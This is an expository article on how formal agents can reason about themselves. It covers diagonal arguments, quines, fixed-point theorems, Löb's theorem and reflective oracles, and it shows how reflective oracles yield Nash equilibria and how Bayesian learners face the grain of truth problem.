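# How formal agents can reason consistently about themselves: fixed points, logical markets, proof search and their costs

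## Why an agent cannot simply compute its own choice

A formal agent is a program that chooses an action by working out what each available action would lead to. Real agents are part of the world they act on, unlike the agents in textbook decision theory, which stand outside it and pick the action with the best payoff. A real agent's choice is therefore a fact about the world, and the world often contains other agents whose behaviour depends on what they expect the first one to do. To predict such a world, an agent has to predict itself, and the direct ways of doing so lead to a contradiction or a computation that never finishes. Since the mid-2010s, researchers in logic, computability and game theory have found several constructions that avoid both problems, with very different drawbacks.

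### Two programs play Matching Pennies

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduces the problem with the children's game Matching Pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each choose heads or tails. Even wins a dollar if the choices match, and Odd wins if they differ. Now let both players be deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, each with the other's complete source code. Suppose each program uses that code to predict its opponent correctly and then plays the winning reply.

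No outcome fits this description. If both play heads, Odd predicted that Even would play heads and should have played tails. If Even plays heads and Odd plays tails, Even predicted tails and should have played tails too. The other two outcomes fail in the same way, because the losing program correctly predicted its opponent's move and still made the wrong choice. At least one of the programs therefore cannot be predicting correctly, even though it has complete information about its opponent.

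If Even and Odd each try to predict the other by simulating it, neither ever gets an answer. Even simulates Odd, which starts by simulating Even, which starts by simulating Odd, and so on without end. Faster hardware only adds more levels. A time limit helps at most one player. If Even gives up after a million steps and plays heads by default, Odd can simulate all million steps and play tails, but Even has then predicted nothing. The game theorist Ken Binmore, quoted by Fallenstein and colleagues, argued that a universal machine can predict its opponents but cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

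Giving the players more powerful machines does not solve the problem. Computability theorists often reason about oracles, imaginary outside sources that answer questions no program can answer. The standard one is the halting oracle, which determines whether a given ordinary program will ever stop. If Odd were an ordinary program, Even could use this oracle to check that Odd stops before running it. But Odd can call the oracle too, and the halting oracle covers only programs that make no such calls. A stronger oracle covers programs like Odd, but the same problem returns once the players can use that one.

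AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent, has the same gap. It weighs every computable environment and picks the action with the best expected reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that AIXI itself is not computable. None of its hypotheses can therefore contain AIXI, and if two AIXIs played a game, neither could include the other in its hypotheses.

Classical game theory solves Matching Pennies by letting players choose mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over actions, and finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. In the only equilibrium of this game, both players choose heads with probability 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues object that this approach treats players as special objects that the theorist must list by hand, when physically a player is as ordinary as a rock or a cloud. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues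 (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, add that it is unclear why players who reason from their own beliefs would learn to play any particular equilibrium. The probability of 1/2 looks right, but an agent that predicts and then optimises still needs a way to arrive at it.

### Programs that know their own source code

Even and Odd can both be finite programs, even though each seems to need the other's code inside its own. This follows from Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem (1938). For any computable procedure Q that takes two inputs, the theorem guarantees a program p that, on any input y, does exactly what Q does on the pair (p, y). A programmer can therefore write a program as though it already had its own source code.

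The trick behind this goes by the name of quining, and a quine is a program that prints itself. Here is one in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The string `s` is a template of the whole program with a gap where the string itself belongs. The last line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, so the output is exactly the program. This avoids an infinite regress because the program uses one piece of text twice, once as instructions and once as data. A program can also do more with its source than print it. One task in *Diagonalization Fixed Point Exercises* is to write a program that applies an arbitrary function to its own source, for instance by printing it backwards.

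Two programs can refer to each other by the same device. Game theorists use it in program games, where each player submits a program that reads the opponent's program and then moves. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lets each program see its own code as well, and notes that quining would give the same results if it could see only the opponent's. The paper also needs a rule for programs that never halt, and one option it allows is to count them as having defected. A program can therefore get its own code easily, but predicting what that code will do when it runs is hard.

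### The diagonal argument

A predictor P is a program that reads another program's source and outputs 0 or 1 as a forecast of that program's output. For any such P, we can write a contrarian program C that obtains its own source by quining, runs P on it, and outputs the opposite of the forecast. Any forecast P makes about C is therefore wrong. If P runs forever without making a forecast, C also runs forever, and P has failed to predict this. Since this works for every P, no program predicts all programs correctly.

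The predictor P could be part of the agent C, as the module C uses to predict its own decision. If C then does the opposite of what P predicts, the result is the liar paradox in the form of a program. An agent can have good reason to act this way. In Matching Pennies, Odd wins a dollar by doing the opposite of what Even predicts.

The reasoning is called diagonal after a picture from Georg Cantor. The picture is an infinite table with one row for each program, one column for each program taken as an input, and a 0 or 1 in each cell. Flipping every entry on the diagonal gives a sequence that differs from the first row in the first column, from the second row in the second column, and so on, so it appears nowhere in the table. Cantor used this argument to show that no list contains all real numbers. Applied to programs, it shows that no program decides which programs halt. The argument also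 applies unchanged to programs with a halting oracle, which is the general reason why giving both players the oracle did not help them.

Yanofsky (2003), in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, building on the mathematician William Lawvere, showed that a single scheme produces these results and many others. For plain sets it fits in a few lines. Suppose a set A could name every function from A to B, so that each a in A stands for some function φ(a), and none is left out. Let f be any function from B to B. Define a new function g by

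g(a) = f(φ(a)(a)).

If naming is complete, some p in A names g, so φ(p)(p) = g(p) = f(φ(p)(p)), and φ(p)(p) is a fixed point of f. Since this holds for every f on B, naming cannot be complete if some f on B has no fixed point.

When B = {0, 1}, the flip that swaps 0 and 1 has no fixed point, which is why the predictor P fails. If we replace the two firm answers with a probability x, the flip becomes the function 1 − x, which has a fixed point at 1/2. This is also the equilibrium probability of each move in Matching Pennies.

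### Fixed points that have to exist

An agent that interacts with many others needs a guarantee that consistent beliefs exist in general, not only for one function that happens to allow them. Two theorems from topology provide guarantees of this kind.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every continuous function from a convex, compact set to itself has a fixed point. In finite-dimensional space, compact means closed and bounded, and convex means that the straight line between any two points of the set stays inside it. In one dimension, the graph of a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself is an unbroken curve from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge. The curve starts on or above the diagonal that runs from the bottom left corner to the top right, and ends on or below it. It must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the output equals the input.

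Suppose a forecaster announces a chance x that a road will jam. Some drivers hear the forecast and stay away, so the true chance becomes 0.9 − 0.5x. A forecast of 0.9 would be wrong because it would lower the true chance to 0.45, but a forecast of 0.6 would be correct. By Brouwer's theorem, such a self-confirming forecast exists whenever the true chance varies continuously with the announced one.

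If any of these conditions fails, there may be no fixed point. The function x + 1 moves every point on the number line, which is unbounded. Rotating a circle can also move every point, because a circle without its interior is not convex. And if the drivers' response is discontinuous, the curve can jump across the diagonal without touching it, as it does when all of them stay home if x exceeds 1/2 and all set out otherwise.

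Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem handles jumps of this kind by allowing a function to return a set of acceptable values instead of a single one. A fixed point is then a point x that belongs to its own set of values. Such a point exists when the function is defined on a convex, compact set, each set of values is non-empty and convex, and the graph is closed (it includes all its limit points). John Nash applied the theorem to sets of best replies to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium.

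The liar machine of Fallenstein and colleagues, a good one-dimensional example, asks an oracle whether the machine will output 1 with probability above or below 1/2, then does the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle says "above", so that the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is less than 1/2, the correct answer is "above", and an accurate oracle must always give it, which requires x = 1. If x is more than 1/2, accuracy requires x = 0. At exactly 1/2, both answers are acceptable, and so is any random mixture of them. If we plot the acceptable probabilities of saying "above" against x, the graph is at 1 to the left of 1/2 and at 0 to the right, with a vertical segment joining the two levels at 1/2. The diagonal crosses that segment at the fixed point, x = 1/2. Without mixtures, only the segment's endpoints would remain, and there would be no fixed point.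 Wyeth and colleagues note that an oracle of this type must therefore say "above" to this machine with probability 1/2.

Neither theorem gives a method for finding a fixed point. A function may have many fixed points, with no principled way to choose among them. For example, every point is a fixed point of the function that returns every input unchanged. Some computable continuous functions from the unit square to itself have no computable fixed point.

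### What a formal system can prove about itself

An agent can also reason about other programs without running them, by proving theorems about them in a formal system. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A program can check whether a given sequence of formulas is a proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains.

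Proofs are finite strings, and numbers can encode strings, so a statement about proofs can be written as a statement about numbers. Logicians write □φ (read "box φ") for the arithmetical statement that φ has a proof in the system, and □ₖφ for the statement that φ has a proof of length at most k. An exhaustive search of the proofs up to length k decides □ₖφ. A search with no length limit can confirm □φ by finding a proof, but it can never refute □φ, because there are always longer proofs left to check.

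The diagonal lemma is the counterpart of quining in arithmetic. For any property that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that provably holds exactly when its own code number has that property. Two theorems that follow from the lemma constrain every agent that acts on proofs.

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic does not prove its own consistency.

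Löb's theorem says that if a system proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ, where □φ means that the system proves φ, then it already proves φ. So even a sound system cannot endorse the general principle that whatever it proves is true. It can prove □φ → φ only for sentences it already proves, where the principle adds nothing. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, since "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to a claim of consistency. Löb's theorem can also be stated inside the system as □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which is the characteristic axiom of GL, the logic that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes.

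A small example is the sentence H that states "H is provable". It is not obvious whether H is true. But H is equivalent to □H by construction, so the system proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it also proves H. Because of the same theorem, a consistent agent cannot justify trusting its future proofs by proving that whatever it proves is true. But the theorem also shows that two programs that each search for a proof that the other will cooperate can find one, even though the reasoning seems circular.

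### From computable to limit-computable

Uncomputable functions range from those a program can usefully approximate to those no program can come close to approximating. Wyeth and colleagues distinguish four levels. At each level, a program φ(x, k) approximates a value f(x), where k is the amount of computation used.

| Level | What a program can deliver | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | The exact value, after finitely many steps | The thousandth prime number |
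| Estimable | A value within 1/k of the truth, for any k one asks for | The square root of 2 |
| Lower semicomputable | Guesses that only ever rise and converge to the truth | The probability that a coin-flipping program outputs 1 |
| Limit-computable | Guesses that converge to the truth but may go up and down on the way | Whether exactly one of two given programs halts |

Each level includes the ones above it in the table. Estimable functions can be approximated with a known bound on the error, but lower semicomputable functions in general cannot. For example, to approximate the probability that a coin-flipping program outputs 1, one can run it for k steps on every sequence of coin flips and add up the weight of the sequences that have produced a 1. This total never falls as k grows. But the program is still running on some sequences, and there is no general way to tell how many of them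 will later produce a 1, so the total is a lower bound with an unknown error.

In the last example, there isn't even a lower bound to rely on. An algorithm can run both programs side by side, starting with the guess "no". It changes the guess to "yes" when one program halts, and back to "no" if the other halts, however much later. The guess changes at most twice and ends up correct, but no general method can determine whether the last change has happened. Limit-computability is a real achievement for objects that have to predict machines like themselves, but it is still far from being usable in practice.

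Most strategies fall outside all four levels. A deterministic strategy that chooses between two actions forever is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and Cantor's argument shows that there are more such sequences than programs.

### Three ways out and the yardsticks of cost

Reflective oracles answer randomly when either definite answer would contradict itself. Logical inductors assign prices to mathematical sentences before they have been proved or disproved, so that no efficient betting strategy with limited risk can make unlimited money against those prices. Proof-based agents act only on what they can prove about each other, and take a default action if they find no proof.

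These constructions are hard to compare directly, because each is expensive in its own currency. Five measures make a comparison possible:

- The level of computability, from the table above. It tells whether a program can produce the object at all, and if not, what sort of approximation it can offer.
- Running time, for whatever is computable: the number of steps as a function of the size of the input. Theorists usually call a procedure efficient if it runs in polynomial time, where the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. A computable procedure can miss that mark by an absurd margin.
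- The length of proofs. In an alphabet of two symbols there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, strings of length 100, so for an agent that searches blindly a slightly longer proof is a much longer wait.
- The time until a guarantee takes hold. A theorem may promise that errors shrink to zero eventually and give no date, in which case it is silent about any particular day.
- What the agents must share in advance. Two programs that read each other's code need access to that code, and proof-based cooperation needs formal systems that fit together. Players who rely on a reflective oracle must all consult the same one, and since several different oracles can satisfy the definition, somebody or something has to have picked one for everybody before the game starts.

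## Reflective oracles and the decisions built on them

Game theorists have long been able to formally model games in which a strong player understands a weak player's strategy but not the other way round. Games between equals have been harder to model (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016). Even and Odd are equals, so a halting oracle cannot help both of them. Fallenstein and colleagues proposed an oracle that answers questions about the machines that use it, and avoids contradiction by answering some of them at random.

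### The question and the two conditions

The machines here are programs that can also flip a coin with any rational probability of heads they choose, and call the oracle O. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is the source code of such a machine and p is a rational number between 0 and 1. For now, M must halt with probability 1 and output 0 or 1. The query asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and the oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no.

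Let P(M = 1) be the probability that M outputs 1 when its own calls go to O. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

When the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 0, answer 1, or choose between them at random with any probabilities. The definition is circular because P(M = 1) can depend on the oracle's answers, and those answers have to be right about P(M = 1). It is therefore not obvious that any oracle satisfies the definition.

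Calls to the oracle are independent random events, even when a machine asks the same question twice. The oracle is therefore completely described by one number per query, the probability of the answer 1. This independence is essential in Matching Pennies. If the oracle instead made each random choice once and repeated it to everybody, and Even let the oracle's answer decide its move, Odd could ask the same question, get the same answer, and win every time by playing the opposite side. With fresh randomness for each call, Odd can learn only the probability.

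A machine can find that probability to any desired precision by binary search. It queries the oracle at p = 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and after ten calls it has narrowed the probability to an interval of width 1/1024. Wyeth and colleagues note that a query may happen to hit the exact probability and get a random answer. Either answer leaves the true value at one end of the remaining interval, so the search still converges to it. The search passes M's source code to the oracle and never runs M, so two machines can investigate each other this way without endlessly simulating each other.

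### The liar machine and its opposite

In this notation, the liar machine from the previous section is M = 1 − O(M, 1/2). Every reflective oracle must answer its query with a fair coin flip, since any bias towards one answer would make the other one correct. O(M, p) is always 1 for p below 1/2 and always 0 for p above it, so querying other thresholds shows exactly how likely the machine is to output 1. If M is instead defined as 1 − O(M, 0.3), the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7, and M outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

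The machine T = O(T, 1/2) outputs whatever the oracle predicts it will output. If the oracle always answers 1, T always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. Always answering 0 is also correct, as is flipping a fair coin. No other probability works. If the oracle answered 1 with probability 0.8, for example, T would output 1 with probability 0.8, and the first condition would then require the oracle to answer 1 with certainty. The definition gives no reason to prefer any of the three solutions. This is harmless for a toy machine but matters a good deal when the machines are players in a game.

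### Why a reflective oracle exists

The oracle has to meet its conditions for all machines at once, and the machines may query the oracle about one another in any pattern, including circular ones. Fallenstein and colleagues use Ky Fan's 1952 infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. They write down a guess for every relevant probability, define when one set of guesses counts as an acceptable update of another, and look for a set that is an acceptable update of itself.

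The guesses form two functions. The value query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p), and eval(M) is the probability that M outputs 1. A "machine" includes whatever is on its tapes, so a machine halfway through a run counts as a separate machine with its own eval value.

A new pair (query′, eval′) is an acceptable update of (query, eval) if it follows certain rules. For the oracle's answers, query′(M, p) must be 1 if eval(M) > p and 0 if eval(M) < p. If eval(M) = p, it can be anything from 0 to 1. The rule for eval′(M) depends on what M does in its next step:

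- If M takes an ordinary step and becomes N, then eval′(M) = eval(N).
- If M flips a coin and becomes N with probability r and N′ otherwise, then eval′(M) = r·eval(N) + (1 − r)·eval(N′).
- If M calls the oracle on (K, p) and becomes N after the answer 1 and N′ after the answer 0, then eval′(M) = q·eval(N) + (1 − q)·eval(N′), where q = query(K, p).
- If M halts, eval′(M) is its output. If that output is neither 0 nor 1, any value is allowed.

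Each rule looks one step ahead and no further, so nothing in the construction has to run a machine to the end.

Let f(query, eval) be the set of acceptable updates. The conditions on f and on the set of guesses are the same as in Kakutani's original theorem, except that the guesses may lie in an infinite-dimensional locally convex space.

A pair (query, eval) is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1. The list is countable because there are only countably many programs, tape contents and rational numbers. Averaging two such lists entry by entry gives another, so the set of all such lists is convex. A sequence of lists converges when every entry converges separately. Under this notion of convergence the set is compact, because any product of compact sets is compact (Tychonoff's theorem).

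The set of updates is never empty, because each rule applies to a different entry of the new list and either fixes that entry at a number between 0 and 1 or leaves it free. The set is also closed and convex, because the permitted values of each entry are either a single point or the whole interval. The proof needs random answers to guarantee convexity. If the oracle could answer only 0 or 1 when eval(M) = p, the permitted values would be two separate points, and the set would not be convex.

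The graph is closed if, whenever a sequence of pairs and a sequence of acceptable updates for them both converge, the limit of the updates is an acceptable update of the limit of the pairs. The rules for eval′ are equations made of sums and products, so they carry over to the limit. For query′, if eval(M) is above p in the limit, it is already above p from some point in the sequence onwards, so query′(M, p) is 1 from that point on and also in the limit. The case below p is symmetrical. When the limit of eval(M) is exactly p, every answer is acceptable. A rule that required the answer 1 at ties would break the proof here. With p = 1/2, the values 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on for eval(M) all require the answer 0, but the rule would require 1 at their limit.

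So a self-consistent pair exists. We must still show that its eval values are the true probabilities. By induction on the number of steps T, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most one minus the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. If M halts with probability 1, both bounds converge to P(M = 1) as T grows, so eval(M) = P(M = 1). The rule for query′ is then equivalent to the two conditions in the definition, so the oracle is reflective.

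The paper proves the more general result that, for any set R of queries, we can fix the answers to all other queries however we like and still find an oracle that is reflective on R.

Nothing above provides a method for finding the answers. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, but the proof above does not show this.

### Machines that may never halt

The function eval is also defined for machines that may run forever, but their two bounds can differ. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts. The proof gives only 0.3 ≤ eval(M) ≤ 0.5. If the fixed point has eval(M) = 0.4, the oracle answers 1 for every p below 0.4 and 0 for every p above it, just as it would for a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. This proper distribution is called the completion of M.

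For such machines the second condition is weaker, and requires the answer 0 only when P(M = 0) > 1 − p. In the extreme case of a machine that certainly loops forever, the rules require only that eval stay the same from one step to the next, so the machine's completion can be anything. Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to machines with more than two possible outputs, where each output has its own cutoff and the cutoffs must add up to 1. To ensure this, they restrict the eval values to proper probability distributions from the start.

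A machine can also use the oracle to output 1 with exactly M's completed probability. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, asks the oracle whether M's probability lies above the midpoint, and flips a fair coin. On heads it outputs the oracle's answer and stops. On tails it keeps the half of the interval indicated by the answer and repeats. For a completed probability of 0.4, the first answer is 0 and the next two are 1, and the chance of outputting 1 is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/128 + ... = 0.4. The procedure stops after two rounds on average. So every machine that might run forever has a counterpart that halts with probability 1.

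Sam Eisenstat used reflective oracles to prove a converse to Lawvere's argument, in which a function without a fixed point rules out a complete naming. Every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, so a complete naming might exist for functions with values in that interval. One does exist if we consider only the functions g that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute, in the sense of outputting 1 with probability g(n) on input n. One such machine computes an infinite table with a row for every such function. No ordinary program can do this for ordinary functions that output 0 or 1, because flipping the diagonal (replacing each entry x with 1 − x) produces a function that is missing from the table. With the oracle, the flipped diagonal is in the table. If it is row i, its i-th entry must equal one minus itself, so that entry is 1/2.

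This goes beyond the oracle's existence because it means a machine can list every strategy that machines like itself can follow, with no broken entries, which a learning agent needs.

### Deciding with a single query

To build an agent, Fallenstein and colleagues describe the world as a machine W that contains the agent's program A and returns an outcome. If the agent is unsure which world it lives in, W first picks a hypothesis at random according to the agent's beliefs and then runs it. A second machine, W_A(a), describes what would happen if the agent took action a. The agent takes the action that A returns, so the two machines must agree for that action, which gives W = W_A(A). A utility function u assigns each outcome a rational value between 0 and 1.

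With two actions, 0 and 1, the agent should choose the one with the higher expected utility. It cannot estimate these utilities by running W_A many times, because the world may contain other agents that are trying to do the same. It can, however, describe a machine E that runs each of the two futures once and flips a weighted coin:

E = flip( (u(W_A(1)) − u(W_A(0)) + 1) / 2 )

Here flip(r) outputs 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise. The difference between the two utilities lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving gives a valid probability. The agent's whole program is then A = O(E, 1/2).

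Why is this choice optimal? Let U(a) be the expected utility of action a. Averaging over all the randomness in the two futures gives

P(E = 1) = (U(1) − U(0) + 1) / 2,

which is above 1/2 exactly when U(1) > U(0). In that case a reflective oracle must answer 1, and the agent takes action 1. If U(1) < U(0), the oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes action 0. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal. The argument also works backwards: if A always picks an optimal action, the oracle satisfies both conditions for the query (E, 1/2).

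In the paper's example, action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. If these outcomes have utilities 1 and 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. The oracle's answer depends on E's exact probability and not on any particular run, so the decision doesn't rest on a single, unreliable sample of each future. The agent calls the oracle once, without running E, and then halts. Because it always halts, other programs can safely include it in their own worlds.

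An agent with more than two actions compares the first two, then the winner with the third, and so on, which takes one call fewer than there are actions. Each comparison is a query at the threshold 1/2, which doesn't need to detect ties. Wyeth and colleagues point out that estimating every action's value by binary search and taking the highest fails when two values are equal, because no finite precision can show that they are.

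### From good choices to Nash equilibrium

The decision rule does not refer to opponents, but suppose the world contains n agents that all follow it, and let F(a₁, …, aₙ) be the outcome of their actions. Player i evaluates an action by substituting it for its own move in F and leaving the other players' programs in place. This gives each player a machine Eᵢ and a program Aᵢ = O(Eᵢ, 1/2). The source codes refer to each other in a circle, but Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist.

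Let sᵢ be the probability that player i chooses action 1. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the n queries (Eᵢ, 1/2). In a Nash equilibrium, players give positive probability only to actions that maximise their expected payoff against the others, and the previous argument shows that this condition is equivalent to reflectivity on each query. The players' random choices are independent, as a Nash equilibrium requires, because they come from separate calls.

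Conversely, for any Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the players play it. We first set the answers to the n queries to the equilibrium probabilities. These answers are consistent with each other because, in an ordinary game, the machines Eᵢ consult the oracle only about each other. By the flexible version of the existence theorem, we can then fill in the answers to all other queries. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to extending a set of linearly independent vectors to a basis.

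We can check the theorem on Matching Pennies. Let action 1 be heads, let a win have utility 1 and a loss 0, and let x and y be the probabilities that Even and Odd play heads. Even's expected utility is y for heads and 1 − y for tails, so its machine E outputs 1 with probability y. Odd's expected utility is 1 − x for heads and x for tails, so its machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If y were above 1/2, the oracle would have to make Even play heads every time, so x = 1. Odd's machine would then never output 1, and the oracle would have to make Odd play tails every time, so y = 0, which contradicts the assumption. A y below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, and so does any x other than 1/2. Even and Odd together form a two-part liar machine, and the oracle has to flip a fair coin for each of them.

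The oracle does not always randomize with equal probabilities. Suppose that matching on tails gives Even a utility of 1/3, and nothing else changes. Even is then indifferent between its two moves when y = (1 − y)/3, so the oracle must make Odd play heads with probability y = 1/4. Odd's payoffs are the same as before, and at this equilibrium it is indifferent between heads and tails, so it has no reason of its own to prefer 1/4 to any other probability. This is a familiar puzzle about mixed strategies, and the oracle answers it because 1/4 is the only probability at which all the oracle's answers are correct.

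### One game, three oracles

Games with several equilibria are more awkward. Ann and Ben want to meet, and each can go to the café (action 1) or the station (action 0). Meeting at the café has utility 1 for both, meeting at the station 1/2, and missing each other 0. If Ben goes to the café with probability y, Ann's machine E outputs 1 with probability 1/4 + 3y/4, which is above 1/2 exactly when y is above 1/3. The same is true with the names exchanged. There are therefore three ways to answer the two queries correctly.

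| Probability of the answer 1, for both players | What happens | Expected utility for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both go to the café | 1 |
| 0 | Both go to the station | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | Each picks at random, and they miss each other 4 times out of 9 | 1/3 |

Ann's and Ben's programs, payoffs and knowledge of each other's code are the same in all three rows. Only the oracle differs, and it determines which equilibrium they will play before either of them makes a decision. The definition permits the worst of the three equilibria as well as the best. Wyeth and colleagues write, more mildly, that a reflective oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs.

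The players also have to use the same oracle. Suppose Ann's oracle sends everybody to the café and Ben's sends everybody to the station. Both oracles are reflective, but Ann's describes what Ben's program would do if it used her oracle, and Ben's program uses his own. They end up in different places, each having chosen the best reply to a false prediction.

Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for real players. They think it reasonable for a single agent that predicts its own behaviour, and speculate that it might also suit members of a common culture or the parts of one mind. The last two suggestions seem plausible as analogies, but in both cases something else, such as upbringing or a common design, has already coordinated the players.

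### An ordinary part of the world

"Reflective Oracles: A Foundation for Classical Game Theory" interprets the result as removing the special status of players. An agent that follows the decision rule needs no list of opponents, or even the concept of an opponent. It has a model of the world, some parts of which happen to be other agents, and if they reason as it does, the result is a Nash equilibrium. Classical game theory takes mixed strategies as given, whereas here they come from the oracle's random answers. A theory of single decisions therefore yields the central concept of game theory without further assumptions about games.

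This reading seems right for the other players but less convincing for the agent itself and for the oracle. The paper assumes that a machine with access to the same oracle as the agent can compute the laws of physics. It gives the example of an agent inside a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by fixed rules) whose rules use the oracle. The physics therefore depends on an object that is uncomputable or at best limit-computable.

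The agent still has to locate itself in the world to work out what each action would cause. The machine W_A does this, and formally it only has to agree with W on the action the agent actually takes. This requirement is weak. In the example with $20 and $15, suppose W_A wrongly predicts $0 for action 0 but correctly predicts $15 for action 1. The agent then takes action 1 and gets $15, as predicted. W_A meets the requirement, yet the agent gets $5 less than it could have and sees no evidence of a mistake. The theorem guarantees that the agent takes the best action according to W_A, but not that W_A is right about the actions the agent doesn't take.

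### Why these agents defect

The rule belongs to causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes. To compare two actions, the agent replaces its own output in the model of the world and holds everything else fixed, including the outputs of other agents. Fallenstein and colleagues relate the result to work by James Joyce and Allan Gibbard, who discuss a condition called self-ratification. An action meets this condition if it still looks best after the agent accounts for what choosing it reveals. In Matching Pennies against an accurate predictor, flipping a fair coin meets the condition, but playing heads does not, because it is evidence that the opponent has foreseen heads.

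In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule leads to mutual defection. In this example, each player gets utility 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. When the other player cooperates with probability y, cooperating has expected utility 2y/3 and defecting has 2y/3 + 1/3, so defecting is better by 1/3 whatever y is. With cooperation as action 1, E outputs 1 with probability 1/3, so every reflective oracle must answer 0 and both players defect.

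The same thing happens if the two players are exact copies. Their outputs always agree, so only mutual cooperation and mutual defection can occur, and both copies would prefer mutual cooperation. But each copy compares its options in a model where its own output changes and its twin's does not. Defenders of causal decision theory will say that this is correct, because the agent can't affect its twin's choice. Critics take the case of exact copies as evidence against the theory. The oracle doesn't settle this dispute, because its answers are accurate for whatever machine the agent describes, and the agent's designer chose to describe E.

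Other programs with the same oracle do better. A player can use the interval procedure for sampling from a completion to match its opponent's probability of cooperating. When two such players meet, every shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, so the outcome again depends on the oracle. Garrabrant (2017) uses this example in *Cooperative Oracles* to argue for selecting a reflective oracle whose outcome is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. With such an oracle, the two matching players would both cooperate, and Ann and Ben would meet at the café.

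The obvious version of the proposal fails because it considers all machines. Every machine with a utility function has a counterpart with the opposite one, so any change that helps one machine hurts another, and every oracle counts as optimal. Garrabrant's remedy is to count only the machines to which a computation refers, directly or through others. A bystander who wants the prisoners to defect is then ignored, since neither prisoner's program refers to him. Garrabrant left the details to a coauthor. *Distributed Cooperation*, a post from the same line of research, approaches the problem through ordinary games and describes a procedure for finding a Pareto-optimal equilibrium with any finite number of players and moves.

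A better choice of oracle cannot help causal agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, because the oracle's answers must be consistent and the only consistent outcome for these agents is mutual defection. Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, instead suggested a player that cooperates outright with some small probability ε and otherwise copies its opponent's probability of cooperating. Against a copy of itself, its probability of cooperating, x, must satisfy x = ε + (1 − ε)x. The only solution is x = 1, so the two cooperate under every reflective oracle. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates only with probability ε.

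## Learning agents that use a reflective oracle

The agents of the previous section knew the rules of their game and had each other's source code. Players without this knowledge have to learn from experience. Suppose they play the same game repeatedly, and each player is Bayesian. Each starts with a prior, which gives a weight to every strategy its opponents might be following. After each round, it shifts weight towards the strategies that best predicted the latest moves. It always takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs, with future rewards discounted.

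### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium if every prior contains a grain of truth, that is, if it gives some positive weight, however small, to the strategies the other players actually follow. For example, a player whose prior gives the true strategy a weight of 1/1000 assigns every possible course of play at least 1/1000 of its true probability. Its predictions therefore lose at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, in total compared with those of someone who knew the true strategy, however long the game lasts.

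But the opponents are Bayesian too, so their strategies are best responses to their own priors, and a best response to a class of strategies is usually more complicated than anything in the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing strategy doesn't help. If Ann adds Ben's strategy to her prior, her beliefs change, and so does her best response, which may now be missing from Ben's prior. If Ben then adds her new strategy, his own strategy changes in turn. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over that class.

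Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example based on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Let gₜ be the grim trigger strategy that plans to defect from round t onwards, and switches to permanent defection sooner if its opponent defects first. The strategy g_∞ never defects first. A player who believes that its opponent follows one of these strategies knows that any defection ends cooperation for good, so it only has to decide when to defect first. Its own strategy is therefore also a grim trigger strategy. Two such players either cooperate forever or, after some finite time, both defect forever.

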